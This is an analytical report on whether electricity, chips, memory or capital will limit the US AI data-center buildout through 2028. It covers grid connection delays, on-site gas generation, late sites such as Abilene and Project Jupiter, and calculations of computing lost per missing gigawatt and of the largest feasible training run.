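With roughly 700 machines in 2030, the world could make chips for 200 GW of AI computing a year if it made no other chips. The supply of machines is too large to limit the buildout before 2028. By the end of 2027 there should be 400 to 450 machines, enough for about 115 to 130 GW a year. In August, Patel forecast that the world would add 30 GW of AI computing in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. The 2028 addition would require 54% to 61% of those machines. Memory or factory space could still run out before the machines do.

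Patel and Morgan Stanley disagree about how much power will be available. Patel's chip forecast adds up to 150 GW of computing equipment over three years. If 70% goes to the United States, the current share, US sites will need power for 105 GW of equipment, or around 130 GW with overhead. Morgan Stanley expects about 62 GW of new power over the same years. Patel is therefore forecasting more chips than the bank, and he can call chips the limit only because he also expects far more power. In his view, companies can choose among 16 makers of gas-fired generators, plus fuel cells, solar panels and batteries, whereas no one can replace ASML. That is a good reason to expect chips to be the limit eventually. But if the bank is right about power supply, power will be the limit in the United States until at least the end of 2028.

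### Money

Computing equipment costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, so the 70 GW that Patel forecasts for 2028 would cost about $3 trillion, excluding buildings and power plants. Worldwide capital spending on AI is a little over $1 trillion in 2026. The AI companies' revenue should reach hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, so most of the money has to come from cloud companies, lenders and shareholders.

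A shortage of money can appear and disappear quickly. Patel says that for about four months, suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. Anthropic, by contrast, ordered less computing than it could have because it feared bankruptcy, and then had to look for more when its sales rose sharply.

By the autumn of 2026 there were clear signs of financial strain. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous year had fallen to minus $7.6 billion, and the executive in charge of its AI infrastructure expected it to stay negative for the next few years. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*, reported on a plan to raise cash from chips that Amazon already owned. Nvidia is guaranteeing $105 billion in rent that OpenAI will owe to the data center developer SB Energy, according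 to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. SB Energy has 8.8 GW of projects under contract but has yet to open a data center. Nvidia would be unlikely to guarantee the rent if lenders were happy to rely on OpenAI alone.

Late power also makes money scarcer. Most builders sign up a customer first and borrow against the contract. The British startup Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic, and Bryant notes that Anthropic may be able to walk away without paying anything if Nscale misses its delivery dates. The problem is milder for cloud companies, but Amazon has told shareholders that it must pay for land, power, buildings and chips well before they bring in revenue, and late power lengthens that wait. The simple formula at the start of this section therefore leaves out one effect of a power shortage, which is that it can stop projects that have enough power because their owners' money is tied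 up in delayed ones.

### Idle chips, empty halls and prices

If power is the binding constraint, chips should be piling up without electricity. Internal Amazon emails, reported by Business Insider in October 2026, describe this happening. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) recounts that Amazon expected to take about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August and $3 billion a month after that, and was keeping some of them in warehouses. Wallstreetcn adds that the data centers had room for more racks but too little power to turn them on. An Amazon spokesperson called it "best business practice" to store hardware near a site until the power is ready.

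The amounts are small next to the forecast shortfall. Three billion dollars buys racks for 60 to 75 MW, about 4% of what the United States adds in a month. If Amazon left six months of those deliveries unplugged, less than half a gigawatt would be idle. AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets that are not yet in use, according to 卜, but that total can include half-finished buildings, so it is a poor measure of how many chips lack power.

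The racks in Amazon's warehouses are also evidence that chips are scarce. Amazon used to pay for racks only once they reached a data center. It now pays for them and takes ownership months earlier, apparently because it fears that competitors would otherwise get them.

A chip shortage should instead leave data centers with power but without enough chips to fill them. The closest example is Google, which could not get enough of its own AI chips to fill its data centers, according to Patel. Google filled the remaining space with Nvidia chips. This suggests that US companies with power can usually get chips, though perhaps not the ones they wanted.

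High rents confirm that chips that are already running are scarce, but either a shortage of chips or a shortage of power could cause this. An index of short-term rents for Nvidia's B200 chip stood at $6.01 an hour in October, 40% above its January low. SpaceX has rented out computing for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, two to three times the usual rate, because it had finished building before it looked for a customer. Customers are paying that premium to avoid every kind of wait, so it doesn't show which input is scarce. The prices of the separate inputs would be more informative, but memory and quickly available power have both become more expensive.

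Morgan Stanley does not expect the power shortage to materially affect Nvidia's or Broadcom's results in 2027, according to 李. It expects customers to postpone orders for less efficient chips and for parts such as memory and optical links. Nvidia is more cautious, warning investors in its latest financial report that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hold back its sales.

The evidence suggests that power is the tightest limit for some large US companies in 2026 and could be the tightest for the country through 2028, with memory, factory space and money nearly as tight. Because these other limits could also hold back the buildout, a power shortage may reduce it by less than the full shortfall. If a shortage of memory or credit held the buildout to 80 GW, 15% below Morgan Stanley's forecast of 94 GW, the missing power would reduce it by a further 18 GW instead of 32, and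 if that shortage held it to 62 GW, the missing power would not reduce it at all.

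## How late data centers run when power is short

Much of the power missing from a 2028 forecast would still arrive, only later. The cost of a shortfall therefore depends on time to power, the wait between deciding to build a data center and having electricity to run it. Not all of that wait counts as lateness, because the building takes time too. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as the typical construction time. If work on the building and the power supply starts at the same time, then

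lateness caused by power = time to power − time to build everything else, or zero if that is negative

A data center that takes 18 months to build and 24 months to power opens six months late. If it waits five years for the grid, it opens three and a half years late, unless its owner finds another source of power.

### Waiting for the grid

A developer who has found a site applies for a grid connection. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the steps that follow:

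1. The grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new site attached. It finds the lines and equipment that would overload and estimates the cost of upgrading them.
2. The developer decides whether to go on at that price.
3. The operator works out how to connect the site physically and quotes a price for that too.
4. If the developer accepts, it signs an agreement and the utility starts work on the upgrades.

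Operators often have to repeat the studies because each one assumes that the upgrades planned for earlier projects will be built. When an earlier project withdraws, the results for later ones may no longer be valid. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000.

The best national figures on waits for a grid connection are for power plants, which go through a process similar to that for data centers. Plants that signed connection agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months to do so. Plants that opened in 2025 did so a median of five years after their first request, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. Figures for data centers are mostly local. In Northern Virginia, the wait has grown from two years to up to seven, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*,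 by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, put the wait at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

Waiting for equipment can delay a site even after the studies are finished. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most critical items take over a year to arrive, and that one small part of large transformers takes three to five years. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main equipment lines for the next three to four years. The largest cloud companies avoid some of this wait by ordering transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. Smaller developers often can't afford to order that far ahead.

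Regulators are trying to speed up the studies. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) pressed grid operators to fix their rules for large customers, and one commissioner said FERC would dictate the solutions if they didn't (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026). MISO, which runs a grid between Louisiana and Minnesota, has since proposed a 120-day study for customers above 200 MW and new power plants in the same zone (Howland, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*, 2026). PJM proposed a single one-year review of large customers and power plants in November (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Faster studies will help most at sites that need few upgrades, because the utility still has to build any new lines.

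### Generating power on site

Many developers no longer want to wait for grid power. Sites that would generate some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026).

The usual choice is gas. Utilities prefer combined-cycle plants, which use the heat of a turbine's exhaust to generate more electricity. AI companies often choose simpler turbines based on jet engines. These can cost over 50% more, but they arrive much sooner. The last column of this table applies the formula above to a data center that takes 18 months to build.

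| Source of power | Wait | Lateness | Wait reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, slowest metropolitan areas | 7–10 years | 5.5–8.5 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Grid, Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | up to 5.5 years | Cleanview |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 3–4 years | 1.5–2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 months | 0–6 months | Epoch AI |
| Off-grid solar with gas backup (proposed) | about 2 years | about 6 months | Epoch AI |

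A delay of months is therefore realistic for a company that can get small turbines or that applied for its grid connection years ago. The turbine figures may now be too optimistic. Cleanview reports that waits for combined-cycle turbines are up to seven years, and that waits for the jet-engine type also grew quickly once developers rushed to buy them.

A gas plant also needs an air pollution permit and a supply of gas. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius and its partner obtained 400 MW of engines from a Norwegian maker of cruise ship engines, but opponents have repeatedly blocked the permit to run them. If the plant does not qualify as a minor source of pollution, the developer will have to apply for a major-source permit, which would take years.

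### Epoch AI's case for a delay of months

In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power bottlenecks would probably add "months — but not years" to build-out times. It pointed to the low cost of power relative to chips and compared a tally of the power the United States could supply by 2030 with an assumed 100 GW of demand from AI data centers.

Natural gas is the largest item. GE Vernova plans to make 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, while Siemens plans 22 GW a year through 2027 and over 30 GW by 2028. Together they would make more than 200 GW worldwide by 2030. If US customers receive turbines in proportion to their share of revenue, about 40% at GE Vernova and 20% at Siemens, the US will get about 72 GW from the two companies between 2026 and 2030. Epoch AI assumes that grid planners can count on about 80% of gas capacity at peak demand, which leaves 57 GW.

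AI companies would have to share those turbines with other US buyers. GE Vernova has orders into 2028 and says only a small portion of them relate to data centers, but data centers account for 65% of Siemens's most recent orders. Manufacturers could make more turbines, but they have been wary of expanding too far since a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, according to Cleanview.

Epoch AI assumes that the country will keep installing 40 GW of solar a year, as it did in 2024. That makes 200 GW over five years, which Epoch AI divides by five to get 40 GW of usable data center capacity. This counts all the new panels in the country, and other customers will want some of their output. Off-grid solar could add far more, since one proposal found room for over 1,000 GW in the Southwest. But 2 GW of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan, and Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt-scale data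 center that planned to run mainly on solar.

Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that data centers account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand. If they received half of the new gas and solar power, they would have just under 50 GW, or half of what Epoch AI assumes they will need.

Most of the rest would have to come from data centers that cut back at peak times, which could connect without new power plants. Epoch AI cites a study that found that trimming 0.25% of yearly use would make room for about 76 GW, and trimming 1% would make room for 126 GW. The smaller cut equals 22 hours of full operation. In the study it is spread over about 85 hours, so data centers would give up roughly a quarter of their power during those hours.

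With the full 76 GW, the total would be about 125 GW, well above demand, but with half of it the total would be 87 GW, 13 GW short. The total therefore depends heavily on customers cutting their power use at peak times, which no one has tried at anything like this scale, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Google has agreed to do so in Indiana and Tennessee, and a Texas law now imposes such terms on large new customers. But FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large customers that do not bring matching new power plants, saying it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Cutting back at peak times also does little for a site with no grid connection.

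Even if the country has 100 GW available by 2030, a site due to open in 2027 may open late. Epoch AI argues that data centers can avoid the slowest steps in getting power. New solar plants can wait five to seven years for a grid connection, but Epoch estimates that a data center with its own solar panels and flexible demand could have power in two years.

### What has happened at individual sites

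Two of the fastest projects used different power sources, one mostly gas turbines and the other the grid. Elon Musk's company xAI started with an existing warehouse in Memphis and says it built its first Colossus data center there in 122 days. Works in Progress reports that the site could draw only 8 MW from the grid at first, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Amazon used grid power for the New Carlisle campus it built for Anthropic. Construction began in late 2024, around the same time as at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. New Carlisle had 500 MW by June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026. Cleanview estimates that Abilene had about a fifth as much at that point.

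Abilene is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion project involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counts seven sites, with over 9 GW planned in total. Epoch AI expects Abilene to reach its full 1.2 GW in late 2026 and five of the other sites to be complete in late 2028, but gives no estimated date for the seventh, in Ohio. The table compares earlier and later dates for parts of these sites and for two other projects.

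| Site | Earlier date | Later date or status | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026 | not online in June 2026 | over 2 months |
| Abilene, buildings 7 and 8 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |
| Shackelford County, Texas, first building | late 2026 | probably 2027 | months |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico, first power | late 2026 | first half of 2027 (Oracle) or 2029 (SemiAnalysis) | months or over 2 years |
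| Port Washington, Wisconsin, first power | second half of 2027 | at risk | unknown |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Fermi, Amarillo, Texas, first 1 GW | end of 2026 | no buildings begun by spring 2026 | probably months or more |

The dates for Abilene's last two buildings are Epoch AI's estimates, which it revised in its *Changelog* (2026). The later date for Shackelford County comes from the analytics firm SynMax, as reported by Tom's Hardware. SynMax took late 2026 as the deadline for the whole campus, but Epoch AI says the developer gave that date only for handing over the first building. ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026) reports that the regulator has yet to approve the power lines and other works the Port Washington site needs. The information on Fermi's plans comes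 from Cleanview, which checked the site by satellite.

Power did not cause all of these delays. Late suppliers and slow installation of cooling and electrical equipment caused Nebius's early delays. Power and cooling problems took the first buildings at Abilene offline for days at a time during their first winter, but Cleanview does not say why the later buildings were late.

Power clearly caused what may be the longest delay, at the New Mexico site known as Project Jupiter. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the developer planned two separate gas plants that would each emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter permits. The state regulator calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons a year. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, it ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months. Oracle gave up on turbines in April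 2026 and applied to use fuel cells, which pollute much less.

The fuel cells still needed gas. In March, the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. FERC opened a full review in May, and SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power to 2029. In September, Oracle sent the site's developer a formal notice of energy delays, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). Oracle has said that the opening date still stands.

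Oracle may be able to avoid a long delay by paying more for gas. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) reported in October that the pipeline to the Jupiter data center was due in February 2027, six months late, and that Oracle was considering bringing in gas by truck at four times the price. Oracle has already trucked in gas for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City. If trucks can supply a site as large as Jupiter, the delay could still last only months.

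Epoch AI's claim is more plausible as an average across sites than as a rule for each one. Jupiter accounts for 2.2 GW of the roughly 9.6 GW planned for Stargate. If Jupiter opened two and a half years late and every other Stargate site opened three months late, the capacity-weighted average delay would be about nine months.

This comparison may still understate the effect of power shortages because it includes only sites that developers chose to build, and developers tend to choose places where they expect to get power quickly. The table leaves out any company that gave up on building in Northern Virginia because of the seven-year wait.

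### Counts of late and canceled projects

One count by the research firm Sightline Climate is the source of most 2026 headlines claiming that half of the year's data center projects would be late or canceled. According to Latitude Media, the count covered 777 projects larger than 50 MW. Sightline found that up to 11 GW of capacity due worldwide in 2026 showed no signs of construction. In July, the firm Currence estimated that 30% to 50% of the year's capacity would be late. Currence also reported 777 projects and 11 GW without construction, so its estimate appears to be based on Sightline's count rather than independent confirmation of it.

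Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dispute these figures. Sightline's US data showed about 12 GW due in 2026 and only 5 GW under construction, but SemiAnalysis found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. Many of the projects not under construction were speculative and had no realistic chance of opening in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its own forecast of year-end capacity by only about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that others build for tenants. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast to investors, so it has a reason to defend it, but checking individual sites against permits and satellite images is better suited to the question than counting press releases.

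Other trackers count projects that ran into local opposition:

- Data Center Watch found at least 75 projects delayed or canceled in the first quarter, worth more than $130 billion, according to Fortune (2026).
- It found 45 projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).
- Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*. Local governments stopped 11 of them through denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

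The fall from 75 to 16 does not mean that opposition has faded, since Relae counted only cancellations. RegLayer counted more broadly and found at least 47 large US projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or unable to get approval by October, according to the Korean news site inews24. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) reported that the research firm Bernstein thinks only about 35% of planned sites are feasible.

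None of these counts gives the share of projects that a lack of power delayed or stopped. The closest substitute is Foley's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026), in which about half of respondents called energy the greatest obstacle to building data centers, but they said projects most often break down at regulation and permits. Energy and permitting problems overlap, because residents often object to a data center over its power plant or its effect on their electricity bills. The survey doesn't show that power caused half of all delays.

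### Late buildings and late models

Epoch AI's claim of "months" is about data centers, and a campus that opens six months late doesn't necessarily delay a model by that long. Its owner may be able to train the model at another site, rent chips, or divert some from serving customers. Capacity that one company gives up may also go to another. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity to other sites, and Microsoft then took over 900 MW next door.

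These options are more limited if power is short everywhere. If every site opened six months late, all the industry's new computing would arrive six months late, and there would be few spare chips to rent. A delay at a single campus could also matter more than its share of capacity suggests if a company had planned an especially large training run there.

When only some companies' data centers are late, the frontier may hardly slow down, because the date when someone first trains a more capable model depends mostly on the companies that get their power on time. Abilene's delays left OpenAI with less computing capacity than it had planned, but Anthropic already had a gigawatt campus by March 2026.

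## How much computing a missing gigawatt costs

A data center that opens late costs its owner the computing it would have done in the meantime. One formula converts missing power into FLOP:

FLOP = power × peak FLOP per joule × utilization × time

Power here means the site's total power capacity in watts, and time is in seconds. A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. Peak FLOP per joule is a chip's top speed divided by all the power the site needs per chip, including servers, networking and cooling. Utilization is the share of that top speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 40%, according to EPRI, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

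### One gigawatt of H100s

The H100 is a convenient first example because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI put the chip's top speed at about 10^15 FLOP per second. The chip draws up to 700 W, but a site needs about 1,700 W per chip, including all overhead.

1. One gigawatt divided by 1,700 W gives about 590,000 chips.
2. Their combined top speed is 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP per second.
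3. At 40% utilization, they perform about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP per second.
4. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the total is about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is 20 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP frontier training run. If the site opened six months late, its owner would lose about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, though only part of that would have gone to training.

The formula also works for a real training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW. At 40% utilization, the formula gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI reports.

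### The same gigawatt with 2026 chips

Nvidia began shipping a much faster chip, Rubin, in 2026. Its speed depends heavily on how many binary digits, or bits, it uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less energy to process. Nvidia lists top speeds of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia says a 100 MW data center can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out to 2,500 W per chip.

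That power figure is probably too low for training. It assumes the site uses MaxLPS, Nvidia's system for shifting power between chips as their needs change. Nvidia's documentation bases the same ratio of chips to power on an example site that answers users' requests and has a PUE of 1.1. At that PUE, about 2,270 W per chip reaches the computing equipment. But a Rubin chip alone can draw 2,300 W (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026), so the chips could not all run at full power at once.

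MaxLPS lets a site hold up to 40% more chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure*. Without it, a 100 MW site might hold about 28,600 Rubin chips, at 3,500 W each. Leaving MaxLPS out is a safer assumption for training, because all the chips run under heavy load at the same time. The table applies the formula to 1 GW of each chip, assuming 40% utilization throughout.

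| Chip | Number format | Site power per chip (W) | Chips per GW | FLOP in 100 days (× 10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1,700 | 590,000 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,700 | 590,000 | 4.1 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 3,500 | 286,000 | 3.9 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 3,500 | 286,000 | 17 |
| Rubin with MaxLPS | 16-bit | 2,500 | 400,000 | 5.5 |
| Rubin with MaxLPS | 8-bit | 2,500 | 400,000 | 24 |
| Rubin with MaxLPS | 4-bit | 2,500 | 400,000 | 48 |

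The results for shorter formats may be too high because lower precision can reduce utilization or make training less effective, according to EPRI. Even so, a gigawatt of Rubin chips can do at least four times as much 8-bit computing as a gigawatt of H100s. A one-gigawatt shortfall in 2028 could therefore mean losing far more FLOP than the same shortfall would have in 2024.

### How quickly efficiency improves

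Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that AI chips' computing per watt had grown by 28% a year since 2010, and it used that rate to project a 6 GW training run for 2030. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave a higher rate, enough to double efficiency about every two years.

The choice of chips explains much of the difference. In EPRI's comparison, a set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 improved by 26% a year, while nine widely used AI chips released since 2019 improved by 40% a year. The nine are closer to what AI companies buy, though an average over so few chips is less reliable.

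Growth in the computing a site can do per watt also depends on the number format. Based on the figures in the table, it grew by 18% to 28% a year with 16-bit numbers and by 44% to 56% a year with 8-bit numbers over the roughly four years between the first shipments of the H100 and Rubin. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's main calculating circuits only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation in those formats, but only 1.6 times as fast with 16-bit numbers.

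The 40% rate is therefore reasonable for companies that train with short formats. Major AI labs now widely use 8-bit numbers for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. But a company can switch from 16 bits to 8 only once, and formats can't get much shorter than 4 bits. If they stop getting shorter, a rate closer to 28% would be a better guess.

Sites can also save power outside the chips, which use only about 40% of the total by Epoch AI's estimate. Lowering the PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 would let a site run 27% more chips on the same power, but would leave little cooling overhead to cut.

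OpenAI's growth suggests how much a fleet's computing per gigawatt rises as new chips join old ones. Its data centers had about 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity rose over the same two years from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its 8-bit speed relative to an H100. Power grew 9.5-fold and computing 16.5-fold, so computing per gigawatt grew by about 32% a year. Epoch AI estimated the computing from the power, so this figure is not an independent check on the efficiency trend.

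### How much power new chips need

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed again since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that this slowdown is not statistically significant and might only be temporary, until Rubin sales begin to count.

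If new chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, then running them all requires power for new chips to grow by

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8-fold a year

With efficiency gains of 28%, it would have to almost double. If sales continued at this pace for several years, the total power that AI chips need would grow at about the same rate as the yearly additions.

Patel forecasts that the world will add 30 GW of AI computing in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. This is slower than growth of 1.8-fold a year, which would require about 54 GW in 2027 and 96 GW in 2028. With efficiency gains of 40% a year, the amount of computing added annually at Patel's pace would still grow 2.3-fold in 2027 and twofold in 2028.

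### What happens if a fleet's power stops growing

During a power freeze, an owner can add computing by replacing old chips, and the amount depends on the age of the fleet. Suppose computing per watt improves by 40% a year and a fleet's power is split equally among chips from each of the past four years. Each year, the owner replaces the oldest quarter with the newest chips, which do 3.8 times as much computing per watt as the ones they replace. The fleet's total computing then rises by 40% a year with no extra power.

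A fleet that had been growing fast would gain much less at first. If its power had doubled every year, chips from the oldest of the four years would use only a fifteenth of the power, and replacing them would raise the fleet's computing by 8% in the first year of the freeze. The gains would be 22% in the second year, 50% in the third and 94% in the fourth, as larger batches of chips came due for replacement. The total gain after four years would be the same as in the first example.

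Actual fleets are more like the second example. Epoch AI notes that chips shipped in the past two years make up a large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, even if no older chips have been retired. An owner could speed up the gains by replacing chips after two or three years, but would have to buy more chips and get less use out of each one.

A freeze would still leave the second fleet with only about a sixth of the computing it would otherwise have after two years. If its power had kept doubling, its computing would have grown 2.8-fold a year, reaching 7.8 times its starting level. With frozen power, it would reach 1.3 times its starting level.

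Measuring the loss in FLOP alone may overstate it for companies that run AI agents. Worldwide capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With such efficiency gains, a company with capped power could serve its existing customers with fewer chips and use the rest for training, unless demand grew just as fast.

### Which chips go without power

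An operator that loses 20% of its power can lose less than 20% of its computing by switching off its oldest chips first. The less efficient those chips are compared with the rest, the smaller the loss. In Epoch AI's sales data, the A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents. It draws 400 W, compared with the H100's 700 W, so it does about 55% as much computing per watt. If A100s use 20% of a fleet's power and H100s use the rest, switching off the A100s reduces computing by 12%. If the old chips are H100s and the rest are Rubins, the loss is 4% to 6%. In both of the four-year fleets described above, switching off the oldest chips until power use falls by 20% reduces computing by about 11%.

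The operator could also keep every chip running at lower power. *Green500* (2026), an account of tests on a computing cluster, found that limiting each chip to 450 W instead of 700 W reduced performance by 11% and the energy used for the job by 20%. Because the job took longer, average power fell by about 29%. If AI training responds the same way, an operator could handle a 20% power gap this way and lose at most 11% of its computing. An operator with spare chips could run 40% more chips at the lower setting, which would use the same power as the original fleet and do 25% more computing.

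Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their chips below full power, partly because they are short of electricity, so some of this saving is no longer available. But *The Joule Point* (2026), a study of energy use when AI models answer requests, points out that cloud customers pay by the hour regardless of how much power they use, so they save money by running rented chips at full power.

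Switching off old chips helps only if there is somewhere to run the newest ones. Much of a forecast shortfall consists of new data centers that open late or not at all, which their owners meant to fill with the most efficient chips. An owner could put those chips in an older building, but it may not be able to cool them or deliver enough power to each rack. Many data centers were not ready for Nvidia's previous generation of racks, which draw over 100 kW each, so Nvidia also sold a version that spread the chips over two racks. Nvidia offers Rubin racks only at full density, though customers can also buy the chips in smaller servers.

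If the owner cannot make the swap, they lose the newest chips instead of the oldest. In the two four-year fleets, losing the newest 20% of chips, measured by power use, would reduce computing by 25% to 31%, more than twice the reduction from switching off the oldest 20%.

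## The largest training run that US power allows

A company that loses a fifth of its computing capacity can shrink its largest training run by less than a fifth, or not at all, if it takes chips from other work, trains for longer, combines several sites or builds abroad. How much a shortfall affects the most capable models therefore depends on how much power one training run needs and how much of the country's supply one company can gather for it.

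### What a training run in 2030 would need

In August 2024, Epoch AI published the first detailed estimate of the largest training run that US power could support in 2030. It started from the 27 MW that Llama 3.1 405B needed. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year, a pace that would bring it to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, or 5,000 times Llama's total. Epoch AI expected three changes to hold down the power:

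- Chips would do four times as much computing per watt.
- Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that again.
- Training runs would last three times as long, which spreads the same energy over more days.

Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

The first two savings came early. They imply that 1 GW would perform about 16 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days by 2030, but the calculation in the previous section already gives 17 × 10^27 for the Rubin chips that Nvidia began shipping in 2026. The third saving, from training for longer, is less certain. It assumes that the 2030 run would take 216 days, three times as long as Llama's 72. If the run had to finish in 72 days, it would need 17 GW instead of 6.

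### Where the 8 GW estimate came from

Epoch AI separately estimated that a developer might get 1 to 5 GW at a single campus by 2030, enough for a training run of 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, which was close to the low end, and news reports about a campus planned by OpenAI and Microsoft matched the high end. Epoch AI thought more than 10 GW in one place was unlikely, since 10 GW was the projected capacity of all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the country's largest hub.

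A network of campuses across the country could draw 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The central estimate was 8 GW:

1. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they would have about 90 GW by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI took 37 GW. At 8% growth, they would take about 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
3. The company with the most computing would have 33% of that, or 10 GW.
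4. It would devote 80% of its share to one training run, or 8 GW.

The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to the growth rate. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 12 GW. At 20%, it would get about 60 GW.

### Testing the estimate against 2026

Epoch AI's earlier projection that AI would have 30 GW in 2030 is out of date, since its later projections range from about 50 to 100 GW. Even with the 32 GW shortfall that Morgan Stanley projects, the US would add about 62 GW by 2028, roughly twice Epoch AI's earlier figure for 2030.

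The 33% share looks too high for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Estimates of the US share of the world's AI computing range from 50% to 70%. If all of OpenAI's chips were in the United States, OpenAI would have had 14% to 30% of the US total.

That share is probably rising. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the rents Patel quoted in August, $567 billion would pay for 8 to 11 GW for five years.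 A single developer could therefore plausibly have 10 GW if its revenue keeps up.

The 80% is the hardest factor to defend. Epoch AI seems to have reasoned that developers spend about as much computing on serving a model as on training it. If training compute quadruples every year, then for each unit of computing that serves the current models, four units train the next ones. But this counts all computing that doesn't serve users as training, and most research computing is used for other things.

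Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured the share of research computing budgets spent on final training runs. They took the budgets from the stock market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai and from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They then worked out what each company's released models had cost to train from the FLOP used, the chips' speed and typical rental prices. Final training runs took 9.6% of the budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

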